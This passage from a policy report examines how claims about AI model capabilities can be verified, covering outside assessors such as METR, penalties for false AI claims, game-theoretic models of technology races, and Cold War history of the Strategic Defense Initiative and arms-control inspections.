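Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test models before release. The tests of GPT-5 covered hacking ability and deception, among other things. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. An outside tester sees how a finished or nearly finished model behaves, while an embedded assessor may also see how the company trains it and handles incidents.

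Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require access to source code. It can also fine a company that refuses or supplies misleading information. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may not be able to examine a company's most advanced internal models.

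| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, staff and private data | Whatever each assessor's agreed scope covers | Documents, the model and its source code, for models on the EU market |
| Freedom to publish | Publishes its own assessments | Publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays | Publishes decisions, but must protect trade secrets |
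| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in agreed categories | OpenAI can remove confidential information | The Commission decides, within the law |
| Can the company end it? | Yes | Yes | No |

In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies made a vaguer promise. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which doesn't specify what they may see or publish. In December the White House said that six companies would hire auditors by the end of the year. Those auditors may review internal controls instead of capability claims. They would then check whether staff followed the company's procedures, which staff can do even when the test itself is too easy.

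None of these outsiders works for a legislature. A member of Congress can read what METR publishes, but a committee would have to ask Anthropic for the redacted evidence or subpoena it.

### Penalties for false claims

American regulators have punished several companies for inventing AI or greatly exaggerating it:

- In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, $225,000 and $175,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data to power AI that helped it choose investments, but it had not built that system.
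- In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in on most orders. The SEC imposed no fine.
- In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that Saniger had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines were doing so by hand.
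- The Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, made DoNotPay pay $193,000 over its "robot lawyer". The company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer.

Fines of this size are a weak deterrent. If a company expects a 30 percent chance of exposure, a $225,000 fine outweighs only gains below $67,500. A criminal charge like Saniger's is much more frightening, but prosecutors have to prove intent. These cases were also fairly easy because the advertised product didn't exist or clearly didn't work as described, and none of them involved a real model with a flattering benchmark score.

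California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. It doesn't cover ordinary boasts, such as a false claim that a model is the best at coding, but a company that hid a model's ability to help build a biological weapon might violate it.

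The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be €300 million.

Federal law also makes it a crime to lie about something important in a congressional investigation, punishable by up to five years in prison. This law is much better at deterring false answers than incomplete ones. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had had one too. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not perjury, because the lawyer should have noticed that the businessman had not answered the question and asked again. A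 legislator who asks only whether an interceptor hit its target, or whether a model scored 90 percent, may get a true but misleading answer that breaks no law.

### Questions for a hearing

The failures that GAO found in weapons tests and the AI cases described earlier suggest six questions that are hard to answer evasively.

1. Which version did you test, and can anyone else use it? Meta's leaderboard entry and OpenAI's early o3 both differed from the models the public received.
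2. Who chose the tasks and the pass mark, and did they do so before seeing the results?
3. How many attempts, settings or versions did you try, and which results did you leave out?
4. What help did the system have? This includes hints, extra computing power, special tools and people who stepped in.
5. What did it fail to do? A witness who can't name any failures probably hasn't tested the system very hard.
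6. Who outside your organisation can repeat the test, and has anyone done so?

The questions work just as well on a claim that a model is less capable than people fear. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matters because AI that greatly speeds up AI research could leave governments little time to react. METR examined the claim in the assessment it published in November.

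Asking about versions reveals two problems. First, METR's review covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, so a legislator hearing the claim in December would need newer figures. Second, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private version of the statement was less certain than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

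METR had access to Anthropic's data for 11 weeks and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its main estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic also designed the measure behind that estimate, a version of Epoch AI's index that combines many benchmarks.

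Asking about other attempts matters here because there were many reasonable ways to analyse the data. METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The one that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. An analyst could have quoted 1.4 to reassure Congress or 2.9 to alarm it.

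The question about help matters because Anthropic's statement was about how much AI speeds up research, while METR's figure of 1.9 measures how much faster the models are improving for any reason, including new staff and chips. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so it alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's statement could therefore be correct even if its models are improving about twice as fast as before.

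A committee should ask which parts of research the models still do badly. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and a model may be much worse at deciding which experiment is worth running. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts AI capable of fully improving itself less than a year away. That inference depends heavily on how well models do the research that METR's estimate doesn't cover.

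Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the analysis in full, because most of the best evidence is secret. A committee could ask to see that evidence in a closed session, with METR present to explain it.

Anthropic's public statement was probably defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was. That mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. A legislator who had heard only "not yet" would not have known that the judgment was so close.

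### Objections to outside checks

Some critics doubt that an evaluator can be independent when a company can withdraw its access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the evaluator METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties.

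METR's record is better than this suggests. It took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. Earlier, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR later published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report. An evaluator that was merely protecting its access would probably not have made these criticisms.

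But Gyges is right about the evaluators' lack of authority. Anthropic likens the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners. METR's team for the November assessment was also small, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. Legislators could give evaluators a legal right of access and fund more of them through a levy on all large developers. The cuts at the Pentagon's test office show that legislators would also need to protect the evaluators' budget from the government. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stresses that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

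Companies that object to disclosure because it would give away trade secrets have little reason to refuse to answer most of the six questions. A company reveals almost nothing about its model's design by saying that it ran a test ten times and reported the best result. The concern is serious for training methods, which a rival could copy within months. When the evidence is sensitive, a committee can hear it in private and publish the conclusions. GAO did much the same in 1988, when it issued two versions of its weapons-testing report, one with the classified passages removed and one for readers with clearances.

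Another objection is that audits favour large companies. A $2 million audit takes 0.02 percent of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that brings in $10 million. Large developers might therefore welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out.

Legislators can avoid much of this by exempting small companies from audits, as SB 53 exempts them from its heavier duties. Fraud law would still apply to them, as it did to Nate. Legislators can also require outside evidence only when a company asks them to rely on what its model can or can't do. Developers that publish their weights would spend little on this, because anyone with enough computing power can repeat their tests. The cost would fall mostly on companies that make claims about models nobody else can use.

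## Whether exaggerated claims speed up a race

By the time an auditor or a committee corrects an exaggerated claim, a rival may already have acted on it. The usual worry is that exaggeration makes competitors hurry and take risks they would otherwise avoid. That argument has four steps:

1. A rival believes the claim.
2. The claim changes the perceived gap, which is how far ahead or behind the rival thinks it is.
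3. The rival responds by working faster.
4. Working faster makes its technology less safe.

The argument can fail at any step. A rival with good scientists may discount the claim. If the rival believes it, the effect depends on who made it, since a leader's boast makes the gap look wider and a laggard's makes it look narrower. A rival that thinks it is hopelessly behind may give up instead of speeding up. A company can also sometimes speed up by moving staff from one product to another, without cutting safety tests.

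### A model of a dangerous race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, analysed a race between two states to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. They extended a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who had assumed that the state with the better performance was certain to win. The newer model has four main quantities:

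- Capability, *x*, is a state's research strength, which it can't change during the race.
- Safety, *s*, is the chance that the technology works without a disaster if that state wins. Each state chooses a value between 0 and 1. More safety means worse performance in the race, which is *x* − *s*.
- Enmity, η, is how much a state minds losing. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a state, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − η.
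- Decisiveness, *m*, is how surely a small lead wins.

If a state's performance is *d* ahead of its rival's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

With a lead of 0.2, that chance is 50 percent when *m* is 0, about 77 percent when *m* is 6, and about 98 percent when *m* is 20.

The simplest case is a race that any lead decides, between states that both know the gap in capability, Δ. The laggard can win only by cutting safety. It will do so only while its own risky victory is worth more to it than the leader's victory. Its own victory is worth its own safety level, and the leader's victory is worth 1 − η times the leader's safety level, so the laggard stops cutting when these are equal. The leader then chooses the highest safety at which it still wins:

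leader's safety = min(1, Δ/η)

laggard's safety = (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η)

Since the leader wins, the risk of disaster is 1 minus the leader's safety. The risk is greatest when the states are close together in the race and hate losing to each other.

### What a believed bluff would do

In the races that Emery-Xu and colleagues model, a state either knows its rival's capability or doesn't, and no state lies about its own. Their formulas still give a rough idea of what a successful bluff would do, if we assume that the rival is wrong about the gap in capability and the bluffer knows its true size.

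| Who bluffs | Enmity (η) | True gap | Gap the rival believes | Leader's safety without and with the bluff | Risk of disaster without and with the bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard, to seem closer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67, 0.22 | 33%, 78% |
| Leader, to seem further ahead | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.22, 0.27 | 78%, 73% |
| Leader, to seem further ahead | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67, 0.90 | 33%, 10% |

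When the trailing competitor exaggerates its capabilities, the leader thinks it has to hurry. It cuts its safety level from about 0.67 to 0.22, which more than doubles the risk of disaster.

A leader's exaggeration affects the race by changing how the laggard behaves. With enmity at 0.9, a laggard that is 0.2 behind but believes it is 0.6 behind raises its safety level from 0.02 to 0.07. The leader can then raise its own to 0.27, the sum of the true gap and the laggard's safety level. The improvement is small because a bitter enemy takes almost any risk to avoid losing, however far behind it thinks it is. With enmity at 0.3, the laggard minds losing much less and raises its safety level to 0.7, so the leader can raise its own to 0.9. Under these assumptions, exaggeration by a leader makes the race safer.

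Bluffing also hurts the laggard. The leader still wins, since the laggard couldn't overtake it even with no safety at all, but the leader's technology is now more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both. The laggard would do better to seem weaker than it is. If it made a gap of 0.6 look like 0.9, the leader would choose full safety, and the laggard could then win with a safety level just under 0.4. The risk of disaster would be about 60 percent instead of 33 percent. So in a race like this one, concealment by the laggard is a more likely danger than boasting, because the laggard gains from it. A laggard that boasts anyway is probably addressing another audience, such as investors.

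A competitor that is behind may even pretend to be ahead, as Khrushchev did when he boasted about Soviet missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues blame those boasts for part of the American missile build-up. If enmity is 0.9 and the real leader wrongly thinks it is 0.2 behind, it cuts its safety to 0.02, and the risk of disaster reaches 98 percent.

### Beliefs about more than the gap

Real competitors seldom know the gap so exactly, and luck usually matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each knows only its own. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they are close. In a simulation with enmity set to 0.9, shared knowledge made the race safer when decisiveness was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was higher. Correcting a false belief about a rival's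 capabilities therefore does not always make a race safer.

In the basic model, only the winner uses the technology, so the loser's carelessness harms nobody. But AI companies all run and release models during the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's safety also affected the risk of disaster, the risk rose, because each state got less of the benefit of its own safety efforts.

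Exaggerating the technology may matter as much as exaggerating the gap. A government that thinks progress is rapid and certain will tend to think that a small lead decides the race, and will cut back on safety to get one. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against giving in to such unfounded hype, though their example, the excitement about language models in 2023, now looks like a poor one.

A boast can also change what rivals believe about a company's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other will, but each suspects that the other may be the kind that never stops. If this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.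 Fudenberg and Koh don't study boasts, but a company that exaggerates its determination to build a powerful system could plausibly add to that suspicion, even if its rivals know exactly how good its current model is.

A state can also overestimate its rival without being bluffed. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that, according to Ellsberg, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. Correcting an overestimate may come too late to slow a race that already has its own staff, budget and momentum.

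### Whether speed costs safety

Speed can reduce safety even if a company runs every test it planned. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three equally capable laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each always spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety research. In the model, a year of that research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds, so a laboratory that moves more slowly knows more about how to control each new level of capability when it gets there.

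In Gan's model, three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If all three had to follow a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a published scenario, so the comparison between the two speeds is more informative than either risk figure.

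The laboratories in this model race even though none of them misjudges the others, because the first to finish gets a larger share of the profits, while a catastrophe would hurt them all. Gan attributes about 65 percent of the extra risk to the contest for profits if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Most of the rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others. Exaggerated claims could add to the pressure to race, but the laboratories would still race without them.

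Gan also identifies conditions under which slowing down makes things worse. If all the danger came from models in use rather than from training stronger ones, a slower company might spend longer exposed to it. Delay helps only if people learn enough about safety in the extra time.

### An experiment with real people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of online participants played companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe choices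 could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general taste for risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks enough of them will find some by chance.

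The most consistent pattern was imitation. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of being ahead was less clear. When both players had just played safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by between a fifth and a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. No such reduction appeared among players who had just chosen unsafe development. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its results justify.

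The experiment did not test bluffs, since players saw each other's true positions and choices. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a disaster that affects everyone. If real companies imitate each other as the players did, a claim about how a company develops its model might provoke rivals more than a claim about how good the model is. For example, a laboratory that heard a competitor was skipping safety tests might skip its own. Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing some players a false position or a false choice.

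### The Soviet reply to SDI

Soviet leaders immediately condemned Reagan's speech and accused the United States of trying to undermine the strategic balance, but they were slower to change their weapons programmes. In the third quarter of 1983 the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, planned about 20 meetings, and Podvig found that none was related to the American initiative. Soviet diplomats proposed a ban on space weapons that August, but this continued an older campaign.

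On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved its main response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, two large collections of projects called D-20 and SK-1000. They were meant to give the country the technology for a layered missile defence by 1995, in case it decided to build one. Two years later the leadership approved two cheaper programmes for defeating an American missile defence.

| Programme | Approved | Main contents | What became of it |
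|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | 1985 | Ground-based missile defences, above all a new system around Moscow | The Moscow system entered experimental service in December 1989 |
| SK-1000 | 1985 | Space-based defences, anti-satellite weapons and nearly all Soviet launchers and satellites | Work on the Skif laser spacecraft stopped by September 1987 |
| Protivodeystviye ("counteraction") | 1987 | Missiles better able to get through a defence | The Soviet Union deployed none of the measures, but tested a gliding warhead in 1990 |
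| Kontseptsiya-R ("Concept R") | 1987 | Weapons to destroy the satellites of an American defence | One ground-launched system entered service in April 1991 |

Much of the 1985 package was old work under a new name. The government had first approved the Moscow system in 1978, and SK-1000 even included the Mir space station. Podvig suggests that the industry bundled these projects with the reply to SDI to get more reliable funding.

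Some Soviet work did speed up. Engineers had planned to fly a demonstration version of Skif by the end of 1987. The 1985 decisions brought the flight forward to 1986, even though the spacecraft would then be little more than a mock-up. Like SDI itself, the response was partly for show, because the industry wanted to demonstrate that it could build complex weapons for space. By early 1987 the leadership was worried about the effect on arms talks and cancelled the experiments that looked most like weapons tests. The spacecraft finally flew in May 1987, but a software error in its guidance system kept it from reaching orbit.

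On 14 October 1986 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, asked for faster work on countermeasures to SDI. One proposal was to give a large missile eight second stages, so that it would split into many targets early in its flight. Podvig (2013) reports a Soviet estimate that countermeasures would cost no more than 5 percent as much as a Soviet version of SDI. Countermeasures gave Soviet leaders a way to respond without racing the Americans to build a shield.

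### Arms talks and the end of the Cold War

At Reykjavik in October 1986, just before the Politburo's request, Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, then withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit SDI. In December 1987 Gorbachev nevertheless signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, without getting any limits on SDI.

*The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari, 2008) describes two versions of the argument that SDI pushed Moscow to back down. In one, the Soviet Union spent heavily to match the programme and gave up when it couldn't. In the other, it spent little, but Gorbachev feared the cost and embarrassment of a new contest in advanced technology and looked for a way to avoid it. Reagan argued in 1991 that the Soviet Union could not afford to build large offensive and defensive arsenals at the same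 time. Vladimir Lukin, who had chaired the Soviet parliament's foreign relations committee, said that SDI and the wider American build-up had hastened the Soviet collapse by about five years.

The first version does not match the records well. Podvig found that few of the projects approved in response to SDI were new, that most never got beyond paper research, and that those that did were among the cheapest. Soviet leaders gave little attention to moving military money into the civilian economy until about 1988, after they had made the main decisions about SDI.

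Podvig also argues that SDI made arms control harder. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks in late 1983 over new American missiles in Europe, and its positions had hardly changed when it agreed to return a year later. Soviet weapons builders insisted that the country couldn't cut its missiles while SDI continued. Gorbachev asked Reagan to limit the programme partly because he wanted American help in restraining these weapons builders. He could drop the demand in 1987 because the countermeasures looked cheap and effective.

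There is more support for the idea that Gorbachev feared a new arms race. Lazzari quotes his warning that the Soviet Union would lose one because it was already "at the end of our tether". Podvig's main source, a collection kept by a defence-industry adviser, is better evidence of what the ministries built than of what Gorbachev privately feared. Lazzari concludes that SDI gave Gorbachev one more reason to negotiate, but that he would probably have tried to end the Cold War without it. Most of Podvig's evidence is compatible with this conclusion. SDI did not exhaust the Soviet economy, but the prospect of an arms race may have influenced Gorbachev, who already wanted to escape one.

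### What Moscow was responding to

Inflated test results can explain very little of the Soviet response to SDI. The Pentagon dropped its plan to fake a hit in the Homing Overlay tests before the plan had fooled anyone, and the hit of June 1984 was real. Podvig's account of the Soviet decisions of 1985 and 1987 gives those tests no role. SDI officials did overstate the results of later tests, but those tests began in 1990, several years after the decisions.

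Heating the target might have made the 1984 hit look more impressive than it was, but the capability was real. Soviet officials also had stronger reasons to worry. By 1985 they could see that SDI had its own organisation and a large budget, and they feared that the United States would stop observing the limits in SALT II, an earlier arms treaty. Grand promises about the shield may have added to the alarm, although the Soviet government's own scientists, led by Velikhov, had advised that such weapons were a long way off.

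Soviet ministries could cite SDI to seek money without believing its promises. Similarly, a team at an AI company that wants more computing power may cite a rival's announcement without believing it. An exaggerated claim can therefore speed up a race even if the best-informed people on the other side don't believe it.

Governments reacted fastest to things they could observe. The United States tested an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon for the second time on 13 November 1984. Two weeks later the Soviet government approved Kontakt, a similar weapon for its MiG-31 fighter. Podvig calls Kontakt a direct response to the American weapon, which was not part of SDI. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States gave new priority to its own delayed satellite project and had a satellite in orbit four months later.

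### How AI developers have reacted to each other

Google released its Gemini 3 model in November 2025. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a surge in work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had itself been alarmed three years earlier, when ChatGPT appeared.

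OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo and less than a month after GPT-5.1. Its previous update had taken three months. 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI had moved the release forward in response to Gemini. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, said the code red had helped but was not why the model came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the memo.

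Google's release clearly changed what OpenAI's staff worked on and may have brought a launch forward by days or weeks, but it did not cause OpenAI to build GPT-5.2. Nothing in this episode suggests that OpenAI cut its safety testing. Simo said the model was safer than earlier ones on nearly every measure and that OpenAI released models only after following its safety procedures, though a company under pressure would want to say that whether or not it was true.

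Competition in general may have led Anthropic to weaken its safety rules. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that the company loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. This policy sets out the precautions Anthropic should take as its models become more capable. Voss's article is a trade-news summary, which is thin evidence of a company's motives, and it doesn't link the change to any particular announcement by a rival.

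Companies have also accepted delays during the race. Voss says that OpenAI paused its largest training run of one type in August 2026 after researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity risk. The following month, OpenAI abandoned the release of a new model because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times article *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). These decisions show that a company in a close race doesn't always put speed first. They don't show that competition is harmless, since OpenAI might have been even more cautious without rivals.

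Governments have sometimes responded to powerful models by slowing their own country's companies. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI first gave the model only to trusted partners so that its capabilities could be assessed. OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. A company that exaggerated how well its model could hack might therefore delay its own launch while giving its rivals a reason to hurry.

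Gemini 3 was a working product that OpenAI could test, so the code red is evidence about the effect of a true announcement. An inflated claim can change a rival's plans only if the rival acts before somebody corrects the claim. Google published the real prompts behind its Gemini video the same day, and the low ranking of the released Llama 4 model was public within days. In both cases, rivals did not have much time to change plans that take months to carry out.

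OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath had longer to influence rival laboratories, since four months passed before Epoch AI published a lower result for the released version. But a laboratory that sped up because of the higher score would have been reacting to a real ability. A bluff would be most likely to last if it were about a model that a company used only internally, because rivals could not test it.

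## Whether exaggerated claims lead to demands for verification

A rival that can't test a competitor's internal model may demand that a third party be allowed to test it. If bluffs regularly provoked such demands, bluffing would lead to more openness instead of a faster race. Economic theory gives a good reason to expect this, but the reasoning depends on conditions that competing states and laboratories often don't meet.

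### Why silence can look suspicious

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods may in effect be forced to do so. The same reasoning applies to AI developers that want to look strong. In the earlier cheap-talk example, a developer's capability was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Suppose the developer can now either prove its true score at no cost or stay silent.

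If every developer stayed silent, the rival would assume each had the average score, 50, so developers above 50 would prove their scores. The rival would then know that any silent developer was below 50 and would assume 25, so developers above 25 would prove theirs too. This continues until the rival takes silence to mean a score of zero.

Under these conditions, a developer at 30 that claimed to be at 90 would fool nobody, because a developer at 90 would have proved it. Bluffs would encourage testing, since strong developers would need proof to distinguish themselves from those that were bluffing.

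### Where the argument breaks down

Proving a capability often harms a developer, because a thorough test can reveal how its system works. Suppose that developers' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that the harm from a test is equivalent to losing 20 points, and that every developer below some score *t* stays silent. A rival will assume that a silent developer scores *t*/2, the average for that group. A developer exactly at *t* gets *t* − 20 by proving its score and *t*/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when *t* is 40. So the weakest 40 percent of developers stay silent. If the harm were equivalent to 50 points or more, no developer would offer proof. Since honest developers with secrets to protect may also refuse a test, a refusal is only weak evidence of a bluff.

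It is also easier to show that one has a capability than that one lacks it. A developer can prove that its model finds software flaws by letting a rival watch it find some, but to prove that it has no such model, it would have to open every computer that might store one to inspection. Failing a test proves little, because the failure could be deliberate.

Finally, a rival may not want proof. It can ignore a claim it thinks is false, and if it believes the claim, it is more likely to demand limits on the technology than evidence that the technology works. It has most reason to ask for evidence when it is unsure and a mistake would have serious consequences. A bluffer might welcome limits, since they would restrict a capability it doesn't have.

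### Transparency and security

Secrecy also makes it harder to check that states are keeping to limits. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side could use the information to defeat that state.

In their model, one state can secretly invest in a weapon. The other can offer it a reward for not doing so, or can respond with an attack or an arms build-up. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, a deal can keep the first state honest only if

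[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*

where *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer, λ is the chance that the investment produces the weapon, τ is the chance that the other state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, *G* is what the weapon would gain for its owner, and *k* is the cost of the investment. The left side is the reward that a cheater should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain.

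Suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 20, *G* is 150 and *k* is 5, so the expected gain from cheating is 10. If satellites and spies would catch an investment 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 5.6, and the state will cheat. Inspections that raised the chance of detection to 60 percent would raise the expected loss to 12.8, enough to deter cheating. But if the inspectors also learned where to aim their own country's missiles, that country might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. If every level of monitoring is either too weak to deter cheating or too revealing to be safe, no agreement is possible.

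Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. On their account, it had no banned weapons programme to hide but believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The world was never reassured, which contributed to the 2003 war. The argument about silence didn't hold in this case, so it was a mistake to treat Iraq's refusal as an admission.

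Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, but Britain resisted them because they would have revealed weaknesses in its own forces. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage. Any state that has exaggerated its strength has the same reason to refuse inspections as Britain did.

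Other scholars argue that arms control is rare because of domestic politics, and hawks in both Cold War governments did resist agreements. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have so much influence because neither side will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. This is plausible, but it makes the domestic explanation hard to separate from theirs.

### What Moscow asked for

The Soviet Union answered SDI mainly by demanding limits on space weapons, not by asking to inspect American test results. This made sense because Soviet officials were worried about what the research might produce ten or twenty years later. The records of the Homing Overlay Experiment would have shown only whether one interceptor had hit one target.

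Some scientists looked for a limit that both sides could check. The Federation of American Scientists describes a workshop on measuring the brightness of lasers, which depends on how much power a laser delivers and how tightly it focuses the beam. The Soviet physicist Sagdeev and the American physicist Frank von Hippel signed an agreement in principle to continue the work. A limit on brightness could have ruled out the most dangerous lasers without requiring the two sides to agree on what the lasers were for.

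The American government itself offered inspections. In December 1989 ten Soviet scientists and arms negotiators toured a laser test site in California run by the contractor TRW. According to *Soviets Visit TRW Lab for Precedent-Setting Briefing on SDI Work* (Los Angeles Times, 1989), American officials hoped the tour would advance their proposal for regular laboratory visits under a treaty on missile defences. *Soviet Officials Arrive to Tour Laser Facility*, also from the Los Angeles Times, adds that the site was developing Alpha, a high-energy chemical laser for SDI. The visit was meant to make a real programme more acceptable, so it had little to do with whether earlier test claims were true.

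### The visit to Sary Shagan

A different visit that year did check a disputed claim, but it was a Pentagon claim about a Soviet weapon. The Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* said that the Soviet Union already had lasers at Sary Shagan, a missile-defence test site in Kazakhstan, that could attack satellites. The CIA's *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense*, a memo in the agency's files, warned that another pamphlet might not work, partly because the Pentagon lacked the necessary credibility. It recommended promoting the published material more persistently, perhaps through a speech by the president.

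In July 1989 ten Americans, including scientists and members of Congress, went to see the lasers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured arms control, organised the trip with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Sweet (1989) reports that the invitation came from Velikhov, who had led the Soviet government's assessment of beam weapons.

Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, recorded what their hosts told them and what they saw:

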